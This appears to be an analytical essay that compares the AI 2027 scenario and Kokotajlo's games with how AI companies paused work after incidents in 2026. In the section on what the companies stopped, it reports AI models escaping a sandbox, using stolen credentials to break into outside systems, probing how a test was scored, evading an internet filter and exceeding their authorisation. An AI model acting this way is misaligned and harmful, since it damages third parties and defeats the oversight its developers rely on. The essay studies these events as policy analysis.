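The vote measured what the audience expected of a company in general. Kokotajlo's question, as Qubit reports it, mentioned no failed test or caught deception, so the typical answer, a third of the lead, is an estimate of routine caution. A company that had just caught its AI cheating might give up more. The typical answer is also weak evidence of how often companies would pause. If half of them would give up two-thirds of their lead and the other half nothing, the average would still be a third. People voting by show of hands can see their neighbours' answers, and most of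 this audience did not work at a frontier company. The 40 or so who did are probably better informed than most players, but they were predicting their chief executives' decision.

A cautious government might also want more than this answer offers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that American companies were about six months ahead of China, and his "burn the lead" policy would spend a few of those months on safety. A company that is three months ahead of its rivals and voluntarily gives up one month would fall well short of that, so the government would have to order the rest.

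### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they don't want a pause but do want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

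Kokotajlo remembers a similar demand for a deal in most of his games, and the reasons also match. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the labs want neutral, government-backed checks that a slowdown is real.

Signing such a statement is easy because it commits nobody until the tools exist. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York state legislator Alex Bores says technology companies have long paid lobbyists to do the opposite of what the companies say in public. He cites OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* remember a similar gap between what their players' firms said in public and what they did.

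Some of the alarm inside the companies is sincere, though. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September 2026 because he thought his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger believes Anthropic is doing its best, but he wrote that it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

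Pachocki wrote in the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, three days before. He did not say when full speed would become irresponsible, and a player running the leading company could agree with him and still continue for another turn.

The government has not taken up the request. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying the Chinese wouldn't pause. Kokotajlo still found the employees' statement encouraging. He told Lawfare that until recently the companies had basically said they would race at full speed, which he calls Plan D, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had now more or less endorsed an alternative. After the summer's incidents he lowered his probability for Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent and raised his probability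 for Plan A, the verified deal with China, from 15 to 18 per cent. If his plans cover all the possibilities, the other seven points went to courses such as a modest slowdown or a complete shutdown.

### What the companies stopped

The most serious incident began in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and a more capable research prototype escaped from their sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to early accounts, including Nolan's, the models were after the answers to the test, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded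 in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. The suspect system stopped doing research, so this was a pause in the same sense as in the game. But OpenAI had never meant to sell the prototype, and in the statement Nolan quotes, it mentions no comparable step for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did have customers.

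A broader pause followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This training, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks, prepares its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days later.

OpenAI already had a separate concern about Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety policy. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls but allowed other work to continue. On 1 September it confirmed that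 Astra was at the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, limiting access to the full hacking abilities to a small group. It had presumably decided by then that its controls were good enough.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

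OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces it to an agent that, during training on 20 September, evaded an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only with new safeguards in place and gave no date.

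A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

US export controls also forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities.

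| Who and when | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Break-in at Hugging Face | All use of the research prototype | No end given | Pause of one suspect system |
| OpenAI, early August | Possible critical hacking ability | Work on Astra that did not meet new controls | Not told | Continue with added safeguards |
| OpenAI, August | Break-in at Hugging Face | Some training, including the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Partial pause |
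| Anthropic, August | Break-ins at three organisations (inferred) | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks | Partial pause |
| OpenAI, September | An agent evading an internet filter, or probes of government sites | Other training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Until new safeguards are ready | Pause |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authority in tests | Public release | No new date reported | Release withheld; internal use not told |
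| US government, summer | Dangerous capabilities | Access to two Anthropic models; full release of GPT-5.6 | Several weeks for Anthropic's models | Halt imposed by someone else |

None of the companies announced that it was going back to an older system and rebuilding from there, which is how OpenBrain succeeds in the slowdown ending. Any retraining they did during the pauses is not public.

### Misbehaviour, capability and weak security

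These triggers differ from the one in *AI 2027*, where the company has reason to doubt its system's goals. Hugging Face would have been safe if the models had stuck to their task or if the sandbox had held. Anthropic's break-ins and the evaded filter also involved both misbehaviour and weak security. The government's restrictions and OpenAI's early August controls concerned what the models could do, so an obedient model with the same skills would have triggered them too. Only the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra point to misbehaviour alone, and in that case OpenAI is known to have withheld only the public release.

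The distinction matters because a company can close a security hole by patching the sandbox, adding a monitor and restarting, without knowing whether its model's goals are sound. OpenBrain can't do the same with Agent-4, because its security already depends on the model it suspects.

The warning signs in 2026 were also easier to act on. Hugging Face had evidence of an intrusion, whereas Agent-4's overseers have noisy probes and one odd experiment. Kokotajlo points out in the July interview that the models in the break-in probably had the short-term goal of scoring high on the test. He expects later systems with longer-term goals to fail more ambitiously. A company that stops after a public break-in might not stop when only its safety team suspects a problem.

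Real companies also have legal reasons to stop that the game leaves out. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, and another break-in could bring lawsuits and new laws. In the game, a leading-company player who ignores a probe reading harms nobody outside the company until the AI takes over. The lack of commercial pressure, discussed earlier, may make players more willing to pause than real companies, but the lack of legal pressure makes them less willing, at least where the AI has already hurt someone.

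### Is only the race ending realistic?

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, argues in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the race ending is the only realistic path in the scenario. He was giving his own view, not the institute's. He says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles", though he accepts that its authors didn't present it as realistic.

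Some of his reasons are predictions about how people will behave, which can be compared with the events of 2026. Harms expected many alarms, all so ambiguous that people in power would learn to ignore them. He also expected AI agents to try to escape from their data centres by about August 2027, and thought that almost only alignment researchers would care. The escapes came a year earlier than he expected, and chief executives did care. Amodei signed a call for tools to slow the field down, and OpenAI stopped training. Harms was too pessimistic about how people would respond, at least to alarms this serious.

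He predicted more accurately what leaders would do once they were worried. He doubted that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment very seriously, because leaders used to managing people would try to improve oversight instead of building a different kind of mind. OpenAI's strengthened controls and its conditions for restarting fit that description. The American government's conduct also fits, since officials restricted models for their hacking abilities and Bessent then dismissed a general pause.

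Harms's main objection to the slowdown ending is untested. He thinks that if either the United States or China stopped and went back to older models, the other would overtake it, and that if both stopped, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to other countries. OpenAI's August pause was too short to show whether a rival would have overtaken it. Harms also expects that Agent-4, having read *AI 2027*, would escape before being shut down or prepare for it. OpenAI apparently had no trouble deactivating its prototype, but it wasn't running the company's research or security.

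The mild first steps of AI 2027's slowdown ending now look realistic. OpenBrain begins by monitoring Agent-4 more closely, and real companies have gone further than that for a few weeks. No real company has taken the later steps, in which OpenBrain gives up its best system and most of its lead. Harms wondered how often such outcomes occur in Kokotajlo's games and urged him to compile statistics from his notes.

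### What the pauses cost

We can compare the August pause with the choices in the game by estimating how much lead it cost. At the leader's pace in the invented round, a pause that stops a share *f* of progress for *T* months leaves the company

1.33 × *f* × *T*

months worse off than if it had carried on. How much of OpenAI's progress depended on the training that it stopped is unknown. If it was half, two weeks cost about nine days of lead. Rebuilding from an older system for a whole round costs 2.8 months, about nine times as much. Anthropic's pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's, so the two companies may have lost almost nothing to each other.

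Suspending a system also slows a company less when the system does less of the research. By the scenario's formula, a company with an AI R&D multiplier of 1.5 loses a fifth of its pace if it stops using AI. A company with a multiplier of 50 loses almost four-fifths if it falls back on an older system with a multiplier of 10. AI is already doing more of the work at real companies. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its models write most of the code that goes into its own software, and OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Suspending a system will therefore slow these companies more next time, even if the evidence is no stronger.

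However, OpenAI gave up sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which no player in the game has to do, and it could not have known when its August pause began that the delay would be short. Voluntary pauses are possible despite competition, but everything that happened up to the end of August fits the narrower claim that competition keeps them short and partial.

OpenAI's September pause, which the company had announced by 25 September, is a harder case for that claim because it covers the company's most capable models and has no fixed end. Kokotajlo's audience expected a company to sacrifice about a month of its lead. If the pause stopped all frontier progress from 25 September, OpenAI would reach that limit around 25 October. If the pause lasted longer while rivals carried on, OpenAI would give up more of its lead than the audience expected.
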